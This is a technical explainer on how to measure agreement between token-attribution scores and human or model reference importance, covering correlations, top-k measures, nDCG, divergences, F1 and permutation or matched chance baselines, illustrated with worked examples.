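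Two nearly flat distributions can be uncorrelated and still have a Jensen-Shannon divergence close to 0, which looks like near-perfect agreement. For example, (0.26, 0.24, 0.26, 0.24) and (0.26, 0.26, 0.24, 0.24) have a correlation of 0 but a divergence of only 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1. After min-max scaling and division by the sum, they become (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The correlation is still 0, but the divergence is now 0.5. Min-max scaling has magnified differences that may have been noise, so it isn't obviously the better choice.

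### Function words, punctuation and the first token

Function words such as "the", "of" and "in" make up much of any text. Including them often raises rank correlation, because an attribution can match the reference on many word pairs just by scoring function words below content words, such as "the" below "senator". Excluding them gives a harder test of whether the attribution ranks content words in the same order as the reference.

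Excluding very common words also discards some of what people mark. In Chiang and Lee's film-review snippets, these words made up 10% of the marked words when workers marked only words whose removal would lower their confidence, and 28% when workers followed examples with long phrases. Lists of words to exclude often even contain "not". Zhou and colleagues removed punctuation but kept function words, and they say later work could refine how function words are handled.

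Whether punctuation is noise depends on the task. *Explaining News Bias Detection* cleans up word boundaries to prevent spurious scores from punctuation. But in the news excerpts of Bogaert and colleagues, quotation marks received high attribution scores, and quotation is a recognised feature of news writing. Deleting the marks would have removed a cue the classifiers seem to have used.

The first token often gets a lot of attention, whatever word it is. If it takes 0.6 of the attention in a text, all other words together can have at most 0.4. Suppose "flood" has 0.2, "bridge" 0.12 and "the" 0.08. Dropping the first token and rescaling the other scores to sum to 1 gives these words 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their order stays the same, but any divergence from the reference will be quite different.

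One excerpt in the French study suggests that such scores can reflect position more than meaning. Bogaert and colleagues trained 100 copies of a classifier, of which 43 called the excerpt opinion and 57 called it news. The highest-scoring words in the two groups had little in common except the opening quotation mark and the first word, "Aujourd'hui" ("today"). The researchers suspect that both groups scored these two highly because of their position.

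Anything the researcher excludes has to be removed from both sets of scores before scaling, or the shares will no longer sum to one. Reporting the result with and without function words is also useful. If an attribution matches the reference well only when they are included, its scores may reflect little more than which words are common.

### Turning scores into a selection

When the reference is a set of marked words, researchers often convert the attribution scores into a set of words too, for example by picking the k highest-scoring words or every word that scores above a threshold.

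Chiang and Lee set k separately for each text, to the average number of words its three annotators marked, rounded down. Sarti and colleagues used a threshold of one standard deviation above the mean score when comparing their results with human annotations. They raised it to two standard deviations when looking for striking cases in translations without annotations.

Suppose ten words have scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and six times 0.05. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.08. A threshold one standard deviation above the mean selects two words, and a threshold two standard deviations above it selects one. Under a top-k rule with k = 3, the researcher has to choose between the two words that score 0.1. A top-k rule also selects k words when all the scores are nearly equal, while a threshold may select none.

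Some references have several levels of importance. In the study by Bogaert and colleagues, up to 42 people read each of ten excerpts and marked words as slightly important, important or very important. The 100 classifiers were versions of CamemBERT, a French model related to BERT, that differed only in the random seed used in training. Their attributions came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit for the output back through the network to the tokens.

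The researchers then *discretised* these attributions by sorting the continuous scores into the same four levels, counting unmarked words as the lowest. One version used evenly spaced cut-offs at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The other, which they call human-aligned, set the cut-offs separately for each text so that every level contained as many words as in the human marks.

Similarity was measured by correlating each attribution with the average of all the others and then averaging those correlations. The same was done for the human readers' marks. This gives one figure for agreement among the classifiers and another for agreement among the readers. Neither figure directly shows whether classifiers and readers chose the same words.

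With continuous scores, the classifiers agreed much less on the most important word than on the whole text. This gap was smaller among readers. Dividing the scores into equal steps raised the classifiers' agreement on the top word and lowered their agreement on the whole text. Human-aligned cut-offs strengthened both effects, bringing the classifiers' figures closer to the readers'.

Discretisation can make two classifiers appear to agree more without changing either one. If one scores "Monday" at 0.98 and "figures" at 0.96, and the other does the reverse, their top words differ until discretisation puts both words in the top level. Bogaert and colleagues make a similar point about their own result, citing earlier work which found that ties can inflate correlations without any real improvement in agreement.

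Human-aligned cut-offs also take information from the reference, as does Chiang and Lee's choice of k. Both give the attribution the right number of words in advance, so it can't lose points for selecting too many or too few. That is reasonable if the question is only which words rank highest. But an attribution that spreads its weight over fifty words is a poor match for readers who marked five, so a study that does this should also report how many words a threshold set without the human marks would have selected.

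## The candidate measures and what each rewards

Once both sets of scores are in the same form, the researcher needs a formula that turns them into one number. Zhou and colleagues tried 14 such measures, including correlations, ranking measures from search-engine research, overlaps between sets of words and divergences between probability distributions. The choice of measure can change which of two attributions counts as closer to the reference.

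In an invented example, the reference R is an importance distribution over the eight words of "The court opened an inquiry into war crimes". Attribution A gives the four most important words the right shares but reverses the shares of the other four. Attribution B swaps the shares of "court" and "crimes" and otherwise matches R.

| Word | R | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
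| court | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| opened | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| an | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| inquiry | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| into | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| war | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| crimes | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

Five of the twelve measures below put A closer to the reference, five put B closer, and two give both a perfect score.

| Measure | Best value | A | B | Closer to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
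| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.943 | 0.808 | A |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 0.762 | 0.905 | B |
| Kendall correlation | 1 | 0.571 | 0.786 | B |
| Precision@3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | neither |
| Jaccard@3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | neither |
| nDCG@3, linear gain | 1 | 1.000 | 0.883 | A |
| Rank agreement, top 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | A |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence from R (nats) | 0 | 0.150 | 0.071 | B |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 (nats) | 0 | 0.444 | 0.138 | B |
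| Jensen-Shannon divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.032 | 0.017 | B |
| Total variation | 0 | 0.08 | 0.13 | A |
| Wasserstein distance, in word positions | 0 | 0.12 | 0.78 | A |

### Correlations

Pearson correlation tests whether words with above-average scores in one set also have above-average scores in the other:

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Aᵢ − Ā) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Aᵢ − Ā)²],

where Rᵢ and Aᵢ are the scores of word i, and R̄ and Ā are the averages. It ranges from −1 to 1. A and B contain the same eight numbers as R in a different arrangement, so here the formula simplifies to 1 − Σd²/0.1764, where d is the difference between a word's two shares. The squared differences add up to 0.0100 for A and 0.0338 for B. A scores higher because its errors involve small shares.

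Pearson correlation can handle zeros and ties, but a single large score can dominate it. Suppose two attributions both give 0.6 to a marker at the start of the text. The first gives the next four words 0.2, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.03, and the second gives them the same scores in reverse order. Their Pearson correlation is 0.86, even though they rank the four words in opposite orders.

Spearman's correlation, written ρ, replaces each score with its rank and then applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. If there are no ties, this is the same as

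ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is now the difference between a word's two ranks and n is the number of words. A moves "opened" and "an" by three places each and "The" and "into" by one, so Σd² is 20 and ρ is 1 − 120/504 = 0.762. B moves two words by two places each, so Σd² is only 8.

Kendall's correlation, written τ, is the number of word pairs that the two sets order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Eight words form 28 pairs. A reverses six of them, giving (22 − 6)/28 = 0.571, and B reverses three, giving (25 − 3)/28 = 0.786.

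Both rank correlations also range from −1 to 1, and both favour B because they ignore the size of the importance scores. Swapping "opened" and "an" lowers the correlation as much as swapping two words at the top of the ranking that are the same number of ranks apart. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) compared attention with gradient scores in LSTMs, a type of neural network that came before the Transformer. They argued that the order of the low-scoring words added enough noise to make Kendall's τ misleading, so they used Pearson correlation and Jensen-Shannon divergence instead.

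Pearson correlation removes most of the problem in this example, but Jensen-Shannon divergence still favours B. Changing from ranks to a divergence therefore does not guarantee that errors among unimportant words will have little effect on the score.

Ties affect rank correlations more than any other measure. For Spearman, the usual rule gives tied words the average of the ranks they occupy, and the researcher then has to use Pearson's formula on the ranks, because the shortcut above no longer holds. For Kendall, the usual correction is the version called τ-b,

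τ-b = (C − D) / √[(N − T₁)(N − T₂)],

where C and D are the numbers of pairs in the same and in the opposite order, N is the number of all pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in each set.

Ties in the reference can change which attribution scores higher. Suppose the reference gave zero to "opened", "The", "into" and "an", as summary persistence would if none of them appeared in any summary. The order of these four words in an attribution would then no longer count as an error. A's Spearman correlation would rise from 0.762 to 0.939, while B's would fall from 0.905 to 0.837. With τ-b, A would score 0.886 and B 0.645.

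A's τ-b of 0.886 is the highest that any attribution without ties could reach against this reference, because A orders every pair of words that the reference doesn't tie the same way the reference does. Without the correction for ties, the same comparison gives A 0.786. A study that reports "Kendall's τ" on a reference with many zeros therefore needs to name the version.

All three correlations are undefined when all the scores in one set are equal, because the formula then divides by zero. Dropping such texts may raise the average by removing cases in which the attribution failed to pick out any word, so the number of dropped texts belongs in the results.

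All three correlations also fail to penalize an attribution that is too flat. If a third attribution takes the average of R and an even spread of 0.125 per word, "court" falls from 0.31 to about 0.22 and "an" rises from 0.01 to about 0.07. The words keep the same ranking and their scores lie on a straight line when plotted against R, so every correlation is exactly 1, even though 18% of the importance is on the wrong words, more than in A or B.

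### Measures of the top k words

Precision@k is the share of an attribution's k highest-scoring words that are in the reference's set of important words. Recall@k is the share of the reference's set that appears among those k words. Jaccard@k is the number of words the two sets have in common, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. All three range from 0 to 1.

In the example, the three most important words in R are "court", "inquiry" and "crimes". A and B have the same top three words, so both get perfect scores, even though B puts them in the wrong order.

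If each set contains k words and they share m, precision and recall are both m/k, while Jaccard is m/(2k − m). Two shared words out of three give 0.67 for precision and 0.5 for Jaccard. Both measures always rank attributions in the same order on a single text, so reporting both adds little. Their averages over many texts can still rank attributions differently, because Jaccard gives relatively more credit for a nearly complete match.

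Precision and recall can differ widely when the important set is larger than k. Zhou and colleagues report both for their best attention head in a small Llama model. The head's top word was important in 98.6% of dialogues, but recall@1 was only 0.060. At k = 10, precision was 0.684 and recall was 0.363. They take the low recall as a sign that the head is specialised and captures only some of the important words.

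Much of that low recall is due to the number of important words. The reported precision and recall imply that roughly 16 to 19 words per dialogue counted as important. A single word can cover at most about 6% of them, so a recall@1 of 0.060 is close to the maximum. Ten correct words out of ten would give a recall of only about 0.5 to 0.6. The head's recall@10 is below that limit, but it looks worse than it is to a reader who assumes the maximum is 1.

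These set measures also have a sharp cut-off after place k, so the word in place k counts in full and the next word doesn't count. If several words tie at the cut-off, the result depends on which of them the software happens to include. Such ties can occur on most texts when the reference contains many equal scores. One remedy is to average the result over all ways of breaking the tie.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG@k, adds two pieces of information that the set measures leave out, the reference score of each word and its position in the attribution's ranking. The formula for the unnormalised score is

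DCG@k = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to k,

where gᵢ is the gain, here the reference score of the word that the attribution puts in place i. The denominator is 1 for the top word, 1.58 for the next and 2 for the word after that. Dividing DCG@k by the value for a perfect ranking gives nDCG@k, which ranges from 0 to 1.

For R, the perfect ranking gives 0.31/1 + 0.25/1.58 + 0.18/2 = 0.558. A has the same top three words in the same order, so it scores 1. B ranks "crimes" first and "court" third, which gives 0.18/1 + 0.25/1.58 + 0.31/2 = 0.493, so it scores 0.493/0.558 = 0.883. All of A's errors are below the cut-off, so they don't lower its score.

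Some researchers and software libraries use 2 to the power of the reference score, minus 1, as the gain. This makes little difference with shares below 1, where B would score 0.874, but it can matter a lot with larger numbers. If summary persistence is left as a count out of ten, a word that appears in all ten summaries gets a gain of 1,023 and one that appears in six gets 63. With linear gain, multiplying all reference scores by a constant doesn't change nDCG. A paper that reports nDCG should therefore state both the gain and the scale of the reference.

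When an attribution gives several words the same score, the software still has to put them in some order. An attribution that scores every word the same therefore gets a perfect 1 if the list happens to be sorted by reference score already, even though it expresses no ranking. Zeros in the reference are harmless because they add no gain, unless every reference score in a text is zero. In that case the perfect ranking also scores zero, and the ratio is undefined.

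nDCG gives credit for important words even when they are in the wrong order, so a high score doesn't mean a high percentage of correct choices. B ranks the wrong word first and still scores 0.883, because that word, "crimes", is also important. Even a random order would score well above zero.

### Agreement on features, ranks and signs

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) began by interviewing 25 data scientists who use attributions, at American technology and finance companies, about what they regard as a disagreement. They typically looked at the top five to ten features of an explanation, where a feature is any input to a model (for text, a word). Twenty-one called the set of top features the most critical piece of information, 19 paid attention to whether a feature counted for or against the prediction, and 18 to the order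 of the features.

Four of the resulting measures count words among the top k, with k chosen by absolute size, so that a strongly negative word can be included:

- Feature agreement is the number of words that both top-k lists contain, divided by k.
- Rank agreement counts only the shared words that have the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts only the shared words whose scores have the same sign.
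- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

All four measures range from 0 to 1. Feature agreement equals precision@k when the reference's important set is its own top k. In the example, A and B both have a feature agreement of 1 at k = 3, but rank agreement is 1 for A and 1/3 for B, because "inquiry" is the only one of the three words that B ranks in the same position as the reference.

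The example has no negative scores. Suppose, though, that R recorded support for a verdict and an attribution matched A except that "inquiry" scored −0.25. Its feature agreement would still be 1, but its sign agreement and signed rank agreement would both be 2/3. If B also had the wrong sign for "inquiry", its signed rank agreement would be 0. A user who needs to know whether a word counted for or against a decision would miss this error with most other measures, because they require non-negative scores or compare only absolute sizes.

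Rank agreement can understate similarity when one misplaced word pushes the others down. Suppose an attribution moves "war" from fourth place to first and keeps the remaining words in order. "Court" and "inquiry" are still in the top three, but each has slipped by one place, so rank agreement is 0, although the Spearman correlation over all eight words is 0.857.

Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on an LSTM that classified news texts, using the top k = 11 words, about a quarter of the average text length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, and they interpreted this as disagreement on over 90% of the top words. But two of the gradient methods shared 61% of their top words on average. Low rank agreement can therefore mean that two methods select many of the same words but rank them differently.

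The study also proposes two measures for a set of words that the user chooses. One is Spearman's correlation over those words. The other, pairwise rank agreement, is the share of word pairs that are in the same order in both explanations. Over all eight words of the example, it is 22/28 = 0.786 for A and 25/28 = 0.893 for B. Without ties, Kendall's τ is twice the pairwise rank agreement minus 1, so the two measures contain the same information.

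Choosing the words in advance can be useful when only a few comparisons matter. One participant regularly checked whether an applicant's salary counted for more than the credit score in a loan decision. In the example, a user interested only in whether "court" matters more than "crimes" would give A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. If the user compared "opened" and "an" instead, A would score 0 and B would score 1.

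Pairwise rank agreement mishandles ties. It gives a pair of words 1 if the word listed first is more important and 0 otherwise, so a tied pair also gets 0. Suppose the reference ties "opened" and "an", and the software lists "opened" first. An attribution that ranks "an" higher also gives the pair 0, so it counts as agreeing with the reference, while one that ranks "opened" higher gives it 1 and counts as disagreeing. Listing "an" first would reverse these results. For a reference with many zeros, and therefore many ties, τ-b is safer.

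### Divergences and distances

Measures of this kind compare the shares themselves, so both sets of scores have to be importance distributions. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference is

KL(R‖A) = Σ Rᵢ ln(Rᵢ/Aᵢ).

It is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. The natural logarithm gives the result in units called nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

B has a lower divergence than A although it moves more importance. When an attribution swaps the shares p and q of two words, the swap adds (p − q) × ln(p/q) to the divergence. In B, swapping 0.31 and 0.18 adds 0.13 × ln(1.72) = 0.071. In A, swapping 0.08 and 0.01 adds 0.07 × ln(8) = 0.146, because "opened" gets only an eighth of its share in the reference. A's other swap, between "The" and "into", adds 0.004.

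The direction of the KL divergence also matters. KL(R‖A) becomes large when a word with a high reference score gets very little attribution, and KL(A‖R) becomes large when a word with a very low reference score gets a lot. The two are equal in this example only because all the errors are swaps.

A zero in A that makes KL(R‖A) infinite has a limited effect on total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence. If A's score for "opened" fell from 0.01 to 0 and its score for "an" rose by 0.01, total variation would rise from 0.08 to 0.09 and Jensen-Shannon divergence from 0.032 to 0.047.

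The Rényi divergence adds an adjustable setting α, called its order:

Dα(R‖A) = 1/(α − 1) × ln Σ Rᵢ^α Aᵢ^(1−α).

As its order α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A higher order gives more influence to words whose share in the reference is many times their share in the attribution. At α = 2, A scores 0.444 and B 0.138, a ratio of more than three, compared with about two under Kullback-Leibler. When α is above 1, the result is infinite if the attribution gives zero to any word that has some importance in the reference. When α is between 0 and 1, the result is finite as long as at least one word has a nonzero share in both.

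Published values can be hard to interpret when a study leaves out such details. For the attention head mentioned above, Zhou and colleagues report a Kullback-Leibler score of −4.038 and Rényi divergences of 3.080, 3.496 and 4.033 at orders 1.5, 2 and 3. A divergence can't be negative, so they presumably reversed the sign to make higher values better. But for the same two distributions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence can't exceed a Rényi divergence of an order above 1, and 4.038 exceeds all three. The calculations must differ in direction, unit or the treatment of zeros. A difference in unit would be enough to explain the discrepancy, since 4.038 bits is 2.80 nats, which is below all three Rényi values.

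The formula for the Jensen-Shannon divergence uses the average of the two distributions, M = (R + A)/2:

JS(R, A) = ½ KL(R‖M) + ½ KL(A‖M).

Jensen-Shannon divergence gives the same result whichever set of scores comes first, and it ranges from 0 to ln 2 (0.693 nats, or 1 bit). Some software returns the square root, which would turn A's 0.032 into 0.179, so a reader needs to know which version a study used.

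Total variation is simpler. It adds up the absolute differences between the shares and halves the result:

TV(R, A) = ½ Σ |Rᵢ − Aᵢ|.

Total variation distance is the share of importance that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It ranges from 0 to 1, and zeros and ties need no special treatment. The distance from the reference is 8% for A and 13% for B, so A is closer.

In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several of these measures on the related problem of finding which sentence in a model's source material supports its answer to a question. They removed one sentence at a time from the material and measured how much the model's probabilities for each token of its answer changed. In their tests, Jensen-Shannon divergence did better than Wasserstein distance, total variation and one other measure. They suggest that total variation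 is too coarse because it gives the same value when 5% of the probability moves between unlikely tokens as when 5% moves away from the most likely token, although only the second change ruins the answer.

That argument does not support using Jensen-Shannon divergence for importance distributions. Moving 0.05 from "court" to "inquiry" in R gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.002, while moving 0.05 from "opened" to "into" gives 0.013. Total variation is the same for both errors, but Jensen-Shannon divergence is about six times as large for the one between unimportant words. Whatever made it work better in the study by Li and colleagues, the argument is not a good reason for a researcher who cares mainly about the top words to choose it.

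So far every measure has treated two different words as equally different, whatever they mean and wherever they stand. The Wasserstein distance does not. It is the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into the other, where the cost of each move is the amount of importance multiplied by the distance it travels:

W(R, A) = min Σ Tᵢⱼ d(i, j),

where Tᵢⱼ is the amount moved from word i to word j, and d(i, j) is the distance between them. The minimum is over all ways of moving the importance that turn R into A.

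The Wasserstein distance depends on how the distance between words is defined. If it is the number of positions between them, matching B to the reference means moving 0.13 from "court" to "crimes", six positions away, which gives 0.78. A's errors are between nearby words, so its total is only 0.12. If all distinct words are a distance of 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation, and A is still closer to the reference, at 0.08 compared with 0.13 for B.

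But if the distance is 0.5 between two content words or two function words, and 1 between a content word and a function word, B is closer to the reference, at 0.065 compared with 0.075 for A. A is farther because it moves importance from "opened" to "an".

Li and colleagues make the same objection for a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, where they found no standard distance and the calculation also took a lot of computation. The words of one sentence take little computation, but we still have to choose a distance. Distance in position makes sense if a near miss within a phrase should count for less, for example when a reader's gaze lands one word late. Distance in meaning makes sense if giving "war" the importance of "crimes" is a smaller error than giving it to "the". Zeros and ties cause no problem with either choice.

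### Measures for yes/no references

Most of the measures above are a poor fit if the reference only marks words as important or not. Suppose a person marks "inquiry", "war" and "crimes" in the example sentence. An attribution that ranks these three above the other five has no errors detectable with this reference. But if its scores have no ties, its Spearman correlation with the marks is only 0.845, because the marks tie all the words within each group.

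*Token F1* combines the precision P and recall Q of the selected words:

F1 = 2PQ / (P + Q).

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. The top three words of A and B are "court", "inquiry" and "crimes". Two of these are among the three words marked in the reference, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. The result depends on how the scores were turned into a selection, including how ties at the cut-off were handled. If no words are selected, precision is undefined, and software usually sets F1 to 0.

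Sarti and colleagues report *macro F1*, which is the average of the F1 for the marked words and the F1 for the unmarked words. This can inflate the score when few words are marked. In a text of 100 words with three marked, an attribution that selects no words gets 0 for the marked words and 0.985 for the unmarked ones, so its macro F1 is 0.49. Macro F1 is therefore not comparable with a token F1 from another study.

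Another version, *IOU-F1*, first measures how much the selected passage overlaps with the marked one, using intersection over union (IOU), which is the same calculation as Jaccard. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents an evaluation toolkit that counts an overlap of more than 50% as a match and calculates F1 from the matches. If a person marks "inquiry into war crimes", an attribution that selects "into war crimes" has an overlap of 3/4 and is a match, while one that selects "war crimes" has an overlap of 2/4 and is not. The threshold tolerates small disagreements about where a phrase begins, but a single word can decide whether a selection counts as a match.

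The *area under the precision-recall curve*, or AUPRC, doesn't require a fixed selection of words. It summarises precision and recall at every possible cut-off in the attribution's ranking as a single number from 0 to 1. A common way to calculate it is to average the precision at the position of each marked word.

This reader marked "inquiry", "war" and "crimes". A has the marked words in places 2, 3 and 4, where the precisions are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, an average of 0.64. B has them in places 1, 2 and 4, where the precisions are 1, 1 and 3/4, an average of 0.92. Token F1 gave A and B the same score because it used only the set of top words, not their order. B has the higher AUPRC because it ranks "court", which the reader did not mark, lower than A does.

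AUPRC uses only the order of the attribution scores, so it doesn't show whether the top word scored 0.9 or 0.2. Ties again need a rule, because the order within a group of equal scores changes the precision at each rank. If no word in a text is marked, recall is undefined.

Dhaini and colleagues applied all three measures to eight attribution methods for a classifier of film reviews. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, scored highest on each, with a token F1 of 0.316, an IOU-F1 of 0.206 and an AUPRC of 0.290. The other seven methods had token F1 scores between 0.293 and 0.297. Differences of a few thousandths from one dataset and one classifier are too small to rank those seven. SHAP's lead is clearer, but all three measures use the same human marks, so their agreement isn't three independent pieces of evidence.

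### Choosing by the question

Rank correlations measure how closely an attribution's ordering of all the words matches the reference's. They suit references that distinguish meaningfully between unimportant words, as reading times may. They are less suitable for summary persistence, where about half of the recorded scores are equal and many other words never appear in a summary.

A product that highlights a handful of words needs to highlight the right ones. Precision@k or feature agreement is enough to measure this if all highlights look the same. If stronger colours mark more important words, nDCG@k is a better choice because it also takes the words' order and reference scores into account. In the example, a user who sees only the top four words would notice none of A's errors, but B's errors would change the first word on the list.

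Divergences and total variation test whether each word received the right amount of importance. Total variation is the easiest to interpret, since 0.08 means that 8% of the importance is on the wrong words. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is better when it would be a serious error to give a relevant word almost no importance, such as in an audit that looks for every word a model relied on. Wasserstein distance makes sense only if the researcher can justify a particular distance between words.

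Any comparison of amounts assumes that a share of 0.3 means the same thing in both distributions. In the interviews by Krishna and colleagues, 24 of the 25 data scientists said that the raw values of different methods are not directly comparable. They pointed out that LIME returns the coefficients of a simple model fitted to the predictions, while SHAP returns values that add up to the predicted probability. These remain different quantities even after both are scaled to sum to one, as the formulas require. A divergence is easier to justify when both distributions come from the same procedure, as when comparing the summary persistence of two models.

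When neither set of scores is the reference, as when comparing two models, a measure should also give the same result if the sets are swapped. Zhou and colleagues therefore used Spearman's correlation to compare models with each other, but used nDCG@10 to compare a model's internals with its summaries. Their best attention head had an nDCG@10 of 0.769 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.352. These results are compatible because the head gave high ranks to words that the model tended to keep, while its ordering of all the words matched the reference much less closely.

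## Building a chance level and a ceiling

A score such as the nDCG@10 of 0.769 still needs a chance level, which is what an uninformative attribution would get, and a ceiling.

An attribution can be uninformative in several ways. It may assign scores to words at random, give every word the same score, reflect only a word's position or frequency, or come from an untrained network. Each kind gets a different result on the same measure, so researchers have to state which one their zero point represents.

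### Shuffling the scores

Random order is the usual starting point. A *permutation* procedure finds its chance level in four steps:

1. Calculate the measure for the real attribution.
2. Shuffle the attribution's scores among the words of the same text, leaving the reference as it is.
3. Calculate the measure again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, often 999.

The average over the shuffles is the chance level. If g of the N shuffles do at least as well as the real attribution, the p-value is (g + 1)/(N + 1). Adding the ones prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles could justify. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that 20 random draws are enough to get a p-value below 0.05.

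An example from another field shows why the chance level matters. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, tested three models on 1,500 questions about images, with and without the images. On 20.2% of the questions, the models' average accuracy was the same either way, which suggests that many questions don't need their image. But shuffling the no-image results across questions still gave 17.0%, which leaves an excess of only 3.2 percentage points to explain. The excess was also more stable than the raw share, varying by 4.6 points rather than 14.2 when the researchers left out one model at a time.

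For many measures, a formula gives the average over all possible orders without shuffling. The table applies these formulas to the eight-word example from the previous section, using attributions that contain the same eight shares as the reference R. In the formulas, n is the number of words, K is the number of important or marked words, and H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

| Measure | Average over random orders | Eight-word example |
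|---|---|---|
| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlation | 0 | 0 |
| Precision@3 | K/n | 0.375 |
| Rank agreement, top 3 | 1/n | 0.125 |
| nDCG@3, linear gain | see below | 0.478 |
| AUPRC, three marked words | [H + (K − 1)(n − H)/(n − 1)]/n | 0.528 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence (nats) | Σ Rᵢ ln Rᵢ − (1/n) Σ ln Aᵢ | 0.91 |
| Total variation | (1/2n) Σᵢ Σⱼ \|Rᵢ − Aⱼ\| | 0.47 |

Only the correlations have a chance level of 0, and even they can be far from 0 by chance on short texts. The standard deviation of Spearman's correlation over random orders is 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.38 for eight words and 0.11 for 80. A correlation of 0.35 is unremarkable for an eight-word sentence but about three standard deviations above chance for an 80-word text.

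For this eight-word text, random scores give an average AUPRC of 0.528, so Attribution A's 0.64 is not far above chance. People often use the share of marked words, here 0.375, as the chance level, but that approximation is good only for long texts.

The chance level of precision equals the share of words that the reference marks. Workers marked 36% of words under one of Chiang and Lee's instructions and 21% under another, so random highlights would have a precision of 0.36 and 0.21, respectively.

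For nDCG@k with linear gain, the formula is

E[nDCG@k] = ḡ × Σ 1/log₂(i + 1) / ideal DCG@k, for i = 1 to k,

where ḡ is the average reference score of all words in the text. Under a random order, every place in the ranking has an expected gain of ḡ, so the expected DCG is ḡ times the sum of the discounts. In the eight-word example, this is 0.125 × 2.131 / 0.5577 = 0.478.

A hypothetical 80-word text gives a rough chance level to compare with the 0.769 that Zhou and colleagues reported for dialogues. Suppose 40 of its words have a summary persistence of 0.1, 20 have 0.3, 14 have 0.5 and 6 have 0.9, which is roughly the mix of scores they describe. The average is 0.28, and the discounts for ten places sum to 4.544. The ideal ranking has the six words at 0.9 first, then four at 0.5, for an ideal DCG of 3.594. Chance nDCG@10 is then 0.28 × 4.544 / 3.594, or about 0.35.

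This value depends on the mix of scores. If 20 of the 40 lowest-scoring words never appeared in any summary, it would fall to 0.32. In a 300-word article where 180 words never appear and the other 120 have the same mix of scores as before, it would be 0.13. Zhou and colleagues found that attention heads matched the model's summaries well on dialogues and weakly on news. Part of that gap would appear even if the heads ordered words at random.

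### Flat scores

For divergences, a flat attribution, which gives every word the same score, does better than one with shuffled scores. In the eight-word example, the flat attribution has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.38 nats, compared with an average of 0.91 for shuffled scores. Shuffling often gives an important word a tiny share, which this measure penalizes heavily, while the flat attribution gives every word 0.125.

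An attribution with a divergence of 0.6 would therefore beat random reordering and still be worse than a flat attribution, which gives every word the same score. The chance level also depends on how the random scores are generated. If each word gets a new random score between 0 and 1 instead of one of the shuffled shares, the average divergence is about 0.66. The flat attribution is the stricter and simpler zero point for divergences and total variation, but it can't be used for correlations, which are undefined when all scores are equal.

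### Shuffling within groups

An attribution can beat random order just by scoring function words below content words. If we shuffle attribution B's scores in the eight-word example separately within the content words ("court", "opened", "inquiry", "war", "crimes") and the function words ("The", "an", "into"), the average Spearman correlation with the reference is 0.71, compared with 0 if we shuffle all eight scores together. The difference between the two groups could therefore account for most of B's correlation of 0.905.

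A *matched baseline* holds a property of the words fixed. For example, researchers can shuffle scores only among words of the same part of speech, of similar frequency or in the same tenth of the text. The property doesn't explain any agreement above this baseline.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, show how much matching can change the result. They took 120 web documents from a highlighting platform that one of them operates and asked 18 language models to rank each document's sentences, rather than its words, by importance. They then cut each reader's highlights and each model's ranking to the same size, a fifth of the document's sentences (14 of 70 in the median document).

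Two random selections of that size would share 20% of their sentences. Nakayashiki and Watanabe controlled for position and length by randomly swapping each selected sentence for one that was similar in both. The expected overlap rose to 25.2% for two readers and to 42.0% for two leading models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which tended to choose sentences from the same places. The observed overlap was 29.2% for the readers and 62.3% for the models. The models' overlap was therefore 20 percentage points above the matched baseline, compared with 42 above plain random selection.

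This baseline took three attempts to build correctly. In one failed version, two replacements could land on the same sentence, so the shuffled selections shrank. A selection of a document's opening sentences shrank to 79% of its size, while a random selection shrank only to 94%. The error became apparent because the opening sentences seemed to agree with random selections more than chance allows. In the final version, every comparison with a random selection was within 0.006 of zero. Anyone who builds a matched baseline for words can run the same check with random scores.

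Matching too closely can leave a sentence with no possible replacement but itself. Such a sentence counts the same in the observed and the expected overlap, so it adds nothing to the excess. With their standard tolerance of 10% for depth and length, a typical sentence had seven possible replacements, counting itself, and 4.3% of sentences had only themselves. With a tolerance of 5%, 27.5% did. If every group contained a single word, any attribution would have an excess of zero.

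Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026), in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations*, study this kind of failure in general. A random model usually uses some feature of the observed data, such as how many items each person marked. They give one example in which this prevents the corrected measure from exceeding zero, and another in which the measure is always zero.

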